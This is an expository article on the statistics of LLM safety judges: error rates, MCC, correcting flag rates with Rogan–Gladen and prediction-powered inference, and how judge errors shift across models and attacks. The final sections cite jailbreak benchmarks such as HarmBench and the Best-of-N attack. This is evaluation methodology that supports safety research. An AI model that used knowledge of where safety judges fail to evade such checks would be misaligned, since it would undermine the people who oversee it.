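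That correlation is a better guide than J for a judge whose flag rate will be corrected. For two-way labels, it is called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). An MCC of 1 means that the judge's verdicts always match the reference labels, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show how it relates to J:

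MCC = J × √(*u* × (1 − *u*) ÷ (*p* × (1 − *p*)))

Together with the standard error formula, this implies that the judge with the higher MCC always has the smaller standard error for a given unsafe rate and number of outputs. Judge B has a higher MCC than judge A both when 20% of outputs are unsafe (0.41 versus 0.35) and when 1% are (0.45 versus 0.14).

MCC depends on the unsafe rate, so published values from different datasets aren't comparable. Chicco and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 70% of each class and scores 0.4 on a balanced dataset, while a better one, right on 80% of each class, scores only 0.3 on a dataset with 5% positives. They recommend J for comparisons across datasets. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using each judge's recall and false-alarm rate to calculate the standard error, or MCC, at the unsafe rate expected in the planned evaluation.

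Both J and MCC rely on each judge's error rates staying the same across target models. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this and cite evidence that judges can favour outputs from related models. No single score calculated from pooled counts would reveal this.

### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the safe and unsafe classes, so each error in the smaller class counts for more. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that choosing a medical test by J means treating one miss as equal to (1 − *u*)/*u* false alarms, where *u* is the proportion of cases that are positive. The two errors count equally only when half of the cases are positive.

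In the example with 8.3% unsafe outputs, balanced accuracy weights one miss the same as 11 false alarms, while accuracy weights a miss and a false alarm equally. Judge A raises four extra false alarms for each extra unsafe output it catches, so it ranks higher on balanced accuracy and judge B ranks higher on accuracy. An evaluator can choose between them by deciding whether catching one more unsafe output is worth four false alarms. At an unsafe rate of 1%, J would weight one miss the same as 99 false alarms. Smits notes that this might suit medical screening, where a positive result only leads to a doctor's visit, but advises against using J by default.

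In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guard models, or moderation classifiers, on 79,331 samples. They ranked the models by recall because they consider missed harmful content a greater risk than false alarms. Qwen Guard came first, with a recall of 84.0% and a precision of 68.8%. GPT-OSS Safeguard had a higher precision, 80.7%, but missed about 75% of unsafe samples.

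High precision doesn't guarantee high recall. The most precise judge Yang and colleagues tested found only 23% of unsafe responses. But recall alone is no better as a criterion, because a judge that flags everything has perfect recall. Harsh and colleagues rank PoliteGuard above ShieldGemma because its recall is 58.7% rather than 45.5%. Their recall and precision figures imply that PoliteGuard flags about 54% of safe samples, compared with about 12% for ShieldGemma, so PoliteGuard is barely better than guessing.

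Qwen Guard's recall depends heavily on how its "controversial" label is counted. The model can label a sample safe, unsafe or controversial, and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe would lower recall from 84.0% to 46.8% and move the model from first place to tenth. The false-alarm rate would also fall, from about 46% to 7%, so balanced accuracy would barely change, from 0.69 to 0.70.

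The ranking also has limited relevance to judges of model responses, because the samples are prompts, 54.7% of them are unsafe, and all the safe ones come from a single dataset. That dataset supplies 85% of the samples, and its labels come from an automated toxicity score. For every model except Qwen Guard, the paper's tables of counts imply more false alarms than its precision figures do. Nemotron Safety has a higher balanced accuracy than Qwen Guard on either set of figures, but the size of its lead depends on which set is right.

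### Judges with similar scores can make opposite errors

A single score also doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) combined about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. From their accuracies, 53.6% and 67.8%, a reader could tell that both are poor judges, but not that they fail in opposite ways.

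Balanced accuracy has the same limitation. It equals ordinary accuracy on a set that is half harmful, and it does not show the direction of error on any other set. Without correction, Llama would overstate the unsafe rate in most evaluations, and OLMo would greatly understate a high unsafe rate.

The direction of a judge's errors can also depend on the grading prompt. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in tests of four models on three benchmarks. The direction reversed in four of the 12 combinations, all involving Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. A comparison of two judges should therefore use the evaluation's exact prompts.

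### Agreement no better than a constant answer

High agreement with human labels can be worthless if one label is much more common than the others. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a small pilot on ambiguous instructions, such as commands that appear inside quoted text. Three models answered 18 items each, and one of them then judged all 54 outputs, including its own. Reynolds compared its verdicts with labels assigned by hand.

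On safety risk, the judge agreed with Reynolds on 72.2% of outputs, while a constant judge that always gave the most common label would have agreed on 79.6%. The real judge matched none of the 11 labels that indicated a risk. On task success, both judges scored 66.7%.

Reynolds then repeated the test with two more judges. One of them, Mistral Small, reached 77.8% on task success, well above the constant judge. But it never used the label "partial success", which Reynolds had given to 11 outputs. Its overall score was higher because it didn't make a distinction that the evaluation was meant to measure.

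The pilot is too small to rank judges, and one person wrote both the items and the reference labels. The first judge could see a description of the expected behaviour for each item, which should have made the task easier, yet it still missed most of the rare labels. Comparing a judge's agreement to the constant judge's score takes one extra calculation and would also expose this kind of failure in a larger study. Balanced accuracy includes this comparison, because a constant judge always scores 0.5 on two-way labels.

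### Choosing a metric for each purpose

For filtering live traffic, the best judge is the one whose errors do the least harm. Hu calculates this harm as the false-alarm rate times the safe share of traffic, plus the miss rate times the unsafe share times the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm. If both errors are equally harmful, OLMo has the lowest total of six general models when 5% or less of the content is harmful, even though it misses more than half of the harmful content. Larger models or models with higher recall have the lowest total when harmful content is more common or misses are more harmful.

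The formula should also include the option of not filtering. If 1% of the content is harmful and a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, OLMo's average weighted error is 0.15 per item, while flagging nothing gives 0.10. A company that finds it absurd to prefer no filter probably considers a miss far more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, and should choose its judge using that higher weight. It could also set the highest false-alarm rate that users would tolerate and pick the judge with the best recall within that limit.

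For comparing models, a judge's standard error at the models' expected unsafe rates is more informative than its balanced accuracy. In Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-32B had a false-alarm rate of 18.6% and a miss rate of 8.7%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.86. GPT-4.1 mini had rates of 5.7% and 24.9%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.85. If those rates held in a new evaluation, GPT-4.1 mini would give the smaller standard error whenever less than about 40% of outputs were unsafe. Balanced accuracy is still useful for ruling out poor judges, and it is a better guide when unsafe outputs are common.

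A low false-alarm rate matters most when estimating a low unsafe rate. At an unsafe rate of 1%, Qwen2.5-32B would need about 2.4 times as many outputs as GPT-4.1 mini for the same standard error. The cutoff can matter even more than the judge. If Qwen Guard's error rates from Harsh and colleagues' benchmark applied, counting "controversial" as safe would halve the standard error, so the evaluator would need only a quarter as many outputs. This higher cutoff would work well for measuring how rare harmful content is, but poorly for a filter that must catch most of it. Lee and colleagues use similar reasoning to choose between a judge and human labels alone, comparing the variance of each for the same number of human labels.

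When a judge selects outputs for human review, the right metric depends on what the reviewers will read. If they read every flagged output, the evaluator has to weigh precision against recall. In Collot and colleagues' example, where 8.3% of outputs are unsafe, judge A flags 196 outputs and judge B flags 116. With judge A, reviewers read 80 more outputs and find 16 more unsafe ones, which is five extra outputs read for each extra unsafe one found. If they instead used judge B and read a random sample of the outputs it passed, they would have to read about 25 for each unsafe output found.

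If reviewers read only the cases in which the judge is least confident, the evaluator needs to know whether low confidence predicts errors. None of the metrics based on the four counts measures this. Hu tested whether it does by removing the least confident half of each model's verdicts, as if for human review. The error rate on the remaining half fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but was still 24.7% for OLMo.

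## How can a published unsafe rate be corrected for the judge's errors?

Even a well-chosen judge makes errors, so an evaluator who wants the unsafe rate has to correct the flag rate. This requires human labels, either from an earlier test of the judge or from the outputs under evaluation. When unsafe outputs are rare, 500 labels can give a fairly precise corrected rate or a very imprecise one, depending on which outputs people label.

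### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The correction starts from the earlier formula for the flag rate, here written *p*, with *u*, *r* and *f* again standing for the unsafe rate, recall and the false-alarm rate:

*p* = *f* + (*r* − *f*) × *u*

Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *r* − *f* gives the unsafe rate:

unsafe rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for the failure rate of a language model. The formula works only if the judge is more likely to flag an unsafe output than a safe one.

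Lin and colleagues checked a judge against 500 human labels and found a recall of 98.4% and a false-alarm rate of 13.7%. If that judge flagged 770 of 5,000 new outputs, or 15.4%, and its error rates were the same as before, the estimated unsafe rate would be (15.4 − 13.7) ÷ (98.4 − 13.7), or 2.0%. That is about 100 unsafe outputs, so about 670 of the 770 flags would be false alarms.

This estimate depends on the small gap between the flag rate, 15.4%, and the false-alarm rate, 13.7%, so a slight error in either changes it a lot. If the false-alarm rate on the new outputs were 12%, the same 770 flags would imply an unsafe rate of 3.9%. At 15%, they would imply 0.5%, and above 15.4% the formula gives a negative number, which evaluators usually report as zero.

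### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

An ordinary confidence interval for the flag rate treats the judge's error rates as known. Lee and colleagues build an interval that also counts the uncertainty from the calibration set. Their positive class is "correct", so their sensitivity is the share of safe outputs that the judge passes and their specificity is its recall. In the symbols used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

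[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *u*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *s* + *u*² × *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *t*] ÷ (*r* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of outputs in the evaluation, and *s* and *t* are the numbers of safe and unsafe outputs in the calibration set. The three terms in the square brackets come from the flag rate, the false-alarm rate and recall. Their contributions differ greatly in the example.

| Source of uncertainty | Outputs behind it | Share of the variance |
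|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 5,000 new outputs | 6.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 314 safe outputs in the calibration set | 93.3% |
| Recall | 186 unsafe outputs in the calibration set | less than 0.01% |

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a simple 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here that margin is 4.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0 to about 6.6% after we cut off the negative part. Running the judge on a million outputs instead of 5,000 would lower the upper end only to 6.4%, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 314 safe outputs.

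Lee and colleagues adjust this simple interval to make it more reliable with small samples. They add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, add about two of each to the flag count, and shift the interval's centre slightly. Their interval for this example is 0 to 6.1%.

A simulation tested the method with a judge that had a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Each run had 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs, 100 safe and 100 unsafe. The true unsafe rate varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, with 10,000 runs at each value. Intervals based on the raw flag rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every value.

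Lee and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from two anonymous models and pick the better one, to estimate how often each of six models won. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of responses, and a random 10% of the human votes served as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits, the raw estimates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. An interval that wide can be acceptable for a win rate near 50%, but it would be of little use for an unsafe rate of 2%.

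Neither test shows what happens when the judge's error rates change. The simulation kept them fixed, and the random splits of the Arena data made the calibration and test sets alike.

### Which labels make the interval shorter?

Since safe and unsafe calibration outputs contribute unequally to the variance, an equal number of each is rarely the best choice. Lee and colleagues propose a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels:

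safe labels ÷ unsafe labels ≈ ((1 − flag rate) ÷ flag rate) × √(false-alarm rate ÷ miss rate)

The evaluator first labels a small pilot set, for example ten outputs of each kind, to get rough error rates. In the simulation, this rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split of 200 labels.

For the 5,000 outputs, the rule gives about 14 safe labels per unsafe one, or 467 safe and 33 unsafe out of 500. This would reduce the margin of error from 4.6 to 3.8 points. The rule approximates the unsafe rate with the flag rate. That approximation is poor here, but minimising the variance exactly would reduce the margin by only another 0.1 points.

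The rule is also hard to follow because nobody knows which outputs are safe until someone has labelled them, so it suits evaluators who already have labelled outputs to choose from. More labels narrow the margin only slowly. A margin of 1.5 points would take about 7,100 safe calibration outputs, which is more than the 5,000 outputs people would have to read to label the whole evaluation.

Lee and colleagues ask whether the judge is worth using at all by comparing the corrected estimate with one that uses the same number of human labels directly and ignores the judge. They assume that the judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe outputs and has an unlimited supply of outputs to label. If its accuracy is below about 85%, human labels alone are always better. A judge with 90% accuracy helps only when the unsafe rate is between 17% and 83%. With 99% accuracy, it helps from about 1% upwards.

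The same comparison gives a lower limit of about 17% for Lin and colleagues' judge. At an unsafe rate of 2%, human labels on 500 randomly chosen outputs from the new run would give a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points without any judge. Correcting the judge's flag rate with the 500 earlier labels gives a margin nearly four times as wide.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged outputs separately

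The judge's verdicts are still useful for deciding which outputs people should read. Suppose the evaluator draws 250 outputs at random from the 770 flagged ones and another 250 from the 4,230 unflagged ones. Human reviewers find 32 unsafe outputs in the flagged sample and none in the unflagged sample.

The unsafe rate is the sum of what the two groups contribute:

unsafe rate = flag rate × precision + (1 − flag rate) × unsafe share of unflagged outputs

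Precision in this run is 32/250, or 12.8%, so flagged outputs contribute 15.4% × 12.8%, or about 2.0%, with a margin of 0.6 points. The sample of 250 unflagged outputs contained no misses, so it adds nothing to the estimate. By the rule of three, though, up to 3/250, or 1.2%, of unflagged outputs could be unsafe. Unflagged outputs make up 84.6% of the run, so misses could add at most about one point. Adding both margins gives a cautious upper limit of about 3.6%, compared with 6.6% for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

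Precision is so informative here because it applies only to the flagged outputs, which are 15.4% of the total. An error of one percentage point in precision therefore changes the estimated unsafe rate by only 0.15 points. The same error in the false-alarm rate changes the Rogan–Gladen estimate by nearly 1.2 points, since almost all outputs are safe. The new labels also come from the run itself, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume that the judge behaves as it did in an earlier test.

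The correction is least certain for the unflagged outputs. Finding no misses among 250 of them is what we would expect if the judge's recall were 98.4%, but it is also compatible with a recall of only about two-thirds. If people checked about 1,000 unflagged outputs and found none unsafe, misses could add at most about 0.25 percentage points to the unsafe rate.

Neyman's rule, a formula from survey statistics, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models that label online comments, uses this rule to divide human labels among groups defined partly by the model's flags. In the example, the best split depends on how many misses the evaluator expects. Flagged outputs should get about three-quarters of the labels if recall is 98.4%, but slightly less than half if 0.5% of unflagged outputs are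 unsafe. An equal split is a reasonable compromise if the evaluator doesn't yet know the judge's recall on the new outputs.

The false-alarm rate from a sample of this kind needs weighting because flagged outputs make up half of the sample but only 15.4% of the run. The judge flagged 218 of the 468 safe outputs in the sample, or 46.6%, but weighting the flagged and unflagged groups by their shares of the run gives a rate of 13.7%. Putting 46.6% into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a negative unsafe rate. Precision needs no weighting because it comes from the flagged group alone.

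*Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests models that can call software tools, applies this kind of weighting to real results. Its judge sorts responses into four classes, two of which count as harmful. A human labelled 83 Portuguese responses, 13 to 25 from each class, and the researchers weighted the labels by how often the judge used each class among 16,822 responses. The harmful share was 94.8% according to the judge's verdicts and 82.5% according to the weighted human labels (95% interval 69.4% to 92.9%).

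The interval is wide because a few human labels represent most of the responses. The judge classed about 86% of responses as plain compliance, but only 24 of the human labels came from that class. Each of those labels therefore counts for about 3.6 percentage points of the final figure. Labelling more responses from that class would have narrowed the interval far more than labelling more from the rarer classes.

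### Correcting for precision alone

Some evaluators multiply the flag rate by precision and stop there. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), for instance, corrects attack success rates this way after collecting human labels only for outputs that a judge had flagged. Rearranging the earlier relation between precision and recall shows what this leaves out:

flag rate × precision = recall × unsafe rate

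The result is therefore the true unsafe rate multiplied by recall. The evaluator would have to divide it by recall to include the unsafe outputs the judge missed.

For Lin and colleagues' 500 outputs, multiplying the flag rate of 45.2% by the precision of 81.0% gives an unsafe rate of 36.6%. This is close to the humans' 37.2% because the calculation leaves out only the three unsafe outputs that the judge missed.

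With Said and Sani's judge, the same method makes the estimate worse because it removes the 10 false alarms without adding the 26 misses. Multiplying the 65.6% flag rate in their human-checked sample by the judge's 94.4% precision gives 61.9%. The raw rate was already about 6 points below the reconstructed unsafe rate of 71.5%, and the "corrected" rate is nearly 10 points below it.

Using precision measured on a set of outputs with a different unsafe rate can cause a much larger error. If the evaluator of the 5,000 outputs used the 81.0% precision from Lin and colleagues' sample, the estimated unsafe rate would be 12.5%, about six times too high.

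### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a flag rate without estimating recall and the false-alarm rate separately. It measures how far the judge's flag rate differs from the humans' on a labelled sample and subtracts the difference from the flag rate in the full run:

unsafe rate = flag rate − (false alarms − misses) ÷ labelled outputs

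Statisticians call this a difference estimator. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the run, the estimate is correct on average, however bad the judge is.

Lee and colleagues object that the estimate is biased if the calibration set and the run have different unsafe rates. In Lin and colleagues' sample, false alarms exceeded misses by 8.0% of outputs. At an unsafe rate of 2%, the same judge's false alarms would exceed its misses by about 13.4% of outputs, so it would flag about 15.4%. Subtracting the sample's 8.0 points from that flag rate gives an estimate of 7.4% instead of 2.0%.

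In a simulation of this problem, Lee and colleagues held the true rate at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. PPI was biased whenever the rates differed, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate was not. However, the simulation kept the judge's recall and false-alarm rate the same in both datasets, as the Rogan–Gladen correction assumes.

The next table shows the results of applying each method to the 5,000 outputs. One column uses Lin and colleagues' labels, and the other uses the 500 new labels, weighted by each group's share of the run.

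| Method | With the earlier 500 labels | With 500 new labels from the run |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Flag rate × precision | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| Flagged and unflagged groups added together | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| PPI | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.0% | 2.0% |

All four corrections agree when they use the new labels, but with the earlier labels only the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 2.0%. It does so because the example assumes that the judge's error rates have not changed.

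### Choosing a method when the labels come from the run

If the labels are a random sample of the run, Lee and colleagues' objection to PPI no longer applies. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in that case PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect.

PPI++ refines PPI by adjusting how much weight the judge's verdicts get. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 uses the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues show that with the best weight, no other method in a broad class is more precise in large samples. For safe-or-unsafe verdicts, using the best weight is equivalent to estimating the unsafe share separately among flagged and unflagged outputs, then averaging the two shares weighted by group size.

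Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using about 40 to 50 human labels per pair. The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, as expected of intervals that cover most of the possible range.

The same variance formulas give the precision that 500 labels would achieve in the example with 5,000 outputs, assuming a true unsafe rate of 2.0% and the judge error rates that Lin and colleagues measured.

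| Method | Labelled outputs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Lin and colleagues' 500 | ±4.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 500 random outputs from the run | ±3.7 points |
| PPI | 500 random outputs from the run | ±3.2 points |
| Human labels alone | 500 random outputs from the run | ±1.2 points |
| PPI++ | 500 random outputs from the run | ±1.2 points |
| Flagged and unflagged groups added together | 250 flagged and 250 unflagged from the run | ±0.7 points |

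Ordinary PPI does worse than human labels alone because it gives full weight to a judge whose flags are mostly false alarms. PPI++ would give the judge a weight of only about 0.12, so its result would be almost the same as using human labels alone.

The margin of 0.7 points in the last row assumes a recall of 98.4%. If that recall is correct, the 500 labels give the same margin as about 1,600 random ones. An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on the earlier recall should use the more cautious limit from the rule of three.

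### How many human labels can a judge save?

The small benefit from PPI++ is an example of a general limit. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that when the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, debiasing can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The limit applies to any unbiased method that uses random samples, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of outputs.

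They derive it from the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, which for two-way labels is the MCC. The most that a judge can multiply the value of the human labels by is:

1 ÷ (1 − MCC²)

A judge can double the value of the human labels only if the squared correlation between its verdicts and those labels is at least 0.5. Dorner and colleagues prove that the squared correlation cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels on at least half of the outputs, but its agreement rate is no higher than the share of the model's outputs that are good.

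If 98% of a model's outputs are safe, the judge must agree with humans on more than 98% of them before it can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Lin and colleagues' judge would agree on only about 87%. Its squared correlation with the human labels would be 0.11, so 500 labels combined with the judge would give at most the precision of about 560 labels alone. Its recall is already high, so to match the precision of twice as many labels, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 13.7% to about 1.9%.

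The same judge would be far more useful for a less safe model. In Lin and colleagues' own sample, only 62.8% of outputs were safe and the judge agreed with the humans on 90.8%, so the limit of two does not apply, and under the formula each human label can count for about three labels.

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can have any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100% and still save no labels, because its verdicts can be uncorrelated with the truth.

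The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, judges doubled the value of the labels only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Newer judges may have lower error rates, but the limit depends on how the judge's accuracy compares with the evaluated model's score, so it gets stricter as models become safer.

Dorner and colleagues state the limit for uniform random sampling and mention other sampling designs as a possible way around it. One such design is to read equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs. This uses the judge to find the outputs most worth reading, which is why 500 labels in the example can be worth about 1,600 uniformly sampled ones.

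*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) presents a framework for calculating how many human labels an evaluation needs when a judge's ratings supplement them. It treats expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment and describes human oversight as especially important there.

### Correcting a comparison between two models

Many evaluations compare the safety of two models, and one calibration set can be used to correct both flag rates. The false-alarm rate cancels out if it is the same for both models, as the earlier formula for differences showed. If it is not, the correction can make the comparison worse, because dividing by *r* − *f* enlarges the mismatch along with the real difference. The enlargement is a factor of about 1.2 for Lin and colleagues' judge and 10 for a judge whose *r* − *f* is 0.1.

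Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Youden's J (*r* − *f*) was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than the other model's, but the judge's raw verdicts showed it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared calibration set increased the estimated deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). Using separate calibration sets for the two models removed most of the bias, but the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Only PPI++ with labels from each model correctly identified Gemma as more accurate, though it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true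 size.

A less obvious problem appeared on mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not differ clearly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A shared correction can therefore create a false difference between models even when the calibration set is too small to detect a difference in the judge's error rates.

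*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that significance tests on uncorrected verdicts report too many differences that do not exist. For many agreement metrics, this risk is highest when the judge's agreement with humans is conventionally labeled "almost perfect". The paper adapts nine tests to use prediction-powered inference (PPI) and gives an example in which a judge with "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher to publish a false finding.

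To compare two models' safety evaluations, the evaluator can label flagged and unflagged outputs from each model and estimate each model's unsafe rate separately. This takes twice as many labels as a shared calibration set. In the example, with 500 labels per model and a recall of 98.4% for both, the margin of error on the difference between two unsafe rates near 2% would be about one percentage point.

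## Do a judge's error rates hold for other models, attacks and writing styles?

Suppose two models each give unsafe answers 5% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of those answers for both. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 2% on one model and 8% on the other, it will flag 6.4% of the first model's outputs and 12.1% of the second's. The second model will look almost twice as unsafe, even though both give unsafe answers at the same rate.

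Correcting both models' unsafe rates with a shared calibration set would not help. If half of the set's safe outputs came from each model, the evaluator would measure a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the corrected rates would be 1.6% and 8.4%.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still flag one more often than the other when both are equally unsafe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two systems that are each unsafe half of the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but is expected to flag 46% of one system's outputs and 60% of the other's. These figures imply a recall of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Youden's J is 0.60 for both, so balanced accuracy would not reveal the difference in error rates either.

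### Comparisons that looked different after human review

A judge's false positive rate can depend on which model it is judging. Chouldechova and colleagues cite the example of Claude 2.1, whose distinctive way of answering safely was often labelled harmful by two judges, one using fixed rules and one using GPT-4. The researchers who noticed this reported that these false positives were rare on other models.

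A judge's error rate can also differ for the same model under different conditions. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests whether AI agents become less safe when they keep a memory of past work. The agents acted as office assistants, for example in a medical practice, and could carry information from an earlier case into an unrelated one. The researchers checked their judge on 855 pairs of outputs, one with memory and one without. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe outputs without memory (35 of 772) and 16.5% of those with memory (112 of 678). According to the reference labels, memory raised the unsafe rate by 11 percentage points, but the judge's verdicts showed a rise of about 20 points, nearly twice as large.

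Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, report an effect that disappeared when humans labelled a sample of the responses. They tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents, some of which the researchers had made misleading. One prompt told the model to reconcile conflicting evidence before giving advice. The judge, a small Qwen model, rated 18.1% of Mistral-7B's final recommendations dangerous without this prompt and 56.5% with it. The human annotators rated 6% dangerous without it and 5% with it.

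If the human sample was representative, the judge's false-alarm rate rose from between 13% and 19% to between 54% and 59%. This is probably because the judge tended to flag answers that discussed a risk but declined to give harmful advice, and the prompt encouraged that kind of discussion. Mistral acknowledged the conflicting evidence in 12% of conversations without the prompt and in 97% with it.

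Human review supported another result from the same paper. A prompt that allowed Qwen2.5-7B to express uncertainty cut its danger rate from 67.1% to 35.2% according to the judge, and from 15% to 8% according to the human reviewers. The judge greatly overstated the danger rate both with and without the prompt, but its results showed the same relative drop of about half.

The prompt to reconcile evidence raised GPT-4o-mini's judged danger rate from 0.5% to 38.9%. Yu and colleagues urge caution about the size of this effect but think the direction is probably right. The Mistral result gives reason to doubt even the direction, because the same prompt raised Mistral's judged rate by 38 points and the human labels did not show that rise. The judge also ranked models poorly. Its ranking correlated with the humans' at only 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order.

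Misses can distort comparisons too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares safety training methods, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The researchers sampled 100 outputs that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed. The judge agreed with human labels on 93% of these 200 outputs, and 13 of its 14 errors were misses. The researchers argue that these misses shrink the measured gap between the methods, so the reported improvements are conservative.

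That argument holds only if recall is about the same for every method. Suppose two models have true unsafe rates of 20% and 15%, and the judge catches 90% of the first model's unsafe outputs but only 60% of the second's because they are subtler. Ignoring false alarms, the judge would flag 18% and 9% of their outputs, a gap of 9 percentage points when the true gap is 5. Thirteen misses are too few to show whether recall differed between the methods.

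### The same judge on different sets of outputs

HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests that researchers use to compare attacks on language models. It comes with a trained classifier, based on Llama 2 13B, that judges whether an attack succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared this classifier with three small chat models on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority label was the reference.

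Gao reports each judge's precision, recall and number of true positives. Together, these figures imply that 270 of the responses (45.3%) were harmful, and they determine the last two columns below.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16.0% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 12.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 8.4% |
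| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

The attack success rate for the same 596 responses would range from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The Qwen models have the highest precision, but they miss most of the harmful responses.

Gao concludes that trained classifiers flag too much while prompted chat models miss too much, and recommends using a trained classifier. The evidence that this holds generally is weak, because the chat models were small, Gao did not tune their grading prompt, and HarmBench's developers built this dataset to validate the classifier that ranked first. Chat models did better in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, where GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with humans on 93% and 91% of outputs, and Llama Guard 2, a trained classifier, agreed on 84.5%.

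The HarmBench classifier also did worse on other data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested it on a different labelled set that included 100 benign examples. The classifier's labels matched the experts' on 78.3% of the set, compared with 90.1% in Gao's test, and its false-alarm rate was 26.8%, compared with 16.0%. Many of the false alarms came from the benign examples.

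A difference of that size can make a corrected rate badly wrong. If 5% of a model's outputs are unsafe and the classifier's false-alarm rate on that model is 26.8%, the classifier would flag about 30% of outputs, assuming the recall from Gao's test. Correcting that figure with Gao's false-alarm rate would give an unsafe rate of about 18% instead of 5%.

### Near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

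*A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026) reports the largest human check of judges under attack. The check used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, four target models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 27B) and five attack settings. The settings ranged from sending the request unchanged to Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

The researchers labelled 2,370 of 6,642 responses themselves and hired annotators for the rest. The scale ran from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or above as harmful. They then selected 2,746 of the responses so that half of those for each combination of model and attack were harmful. A judge that guessed at random would be right on 50% of this set.

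Many of the judges did little better than that. When the researchers sent the requests unchanged, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama's responses and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. The balanced set averages only about 137 responses per combination, so each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly eight points, and chance explains some of this spread.

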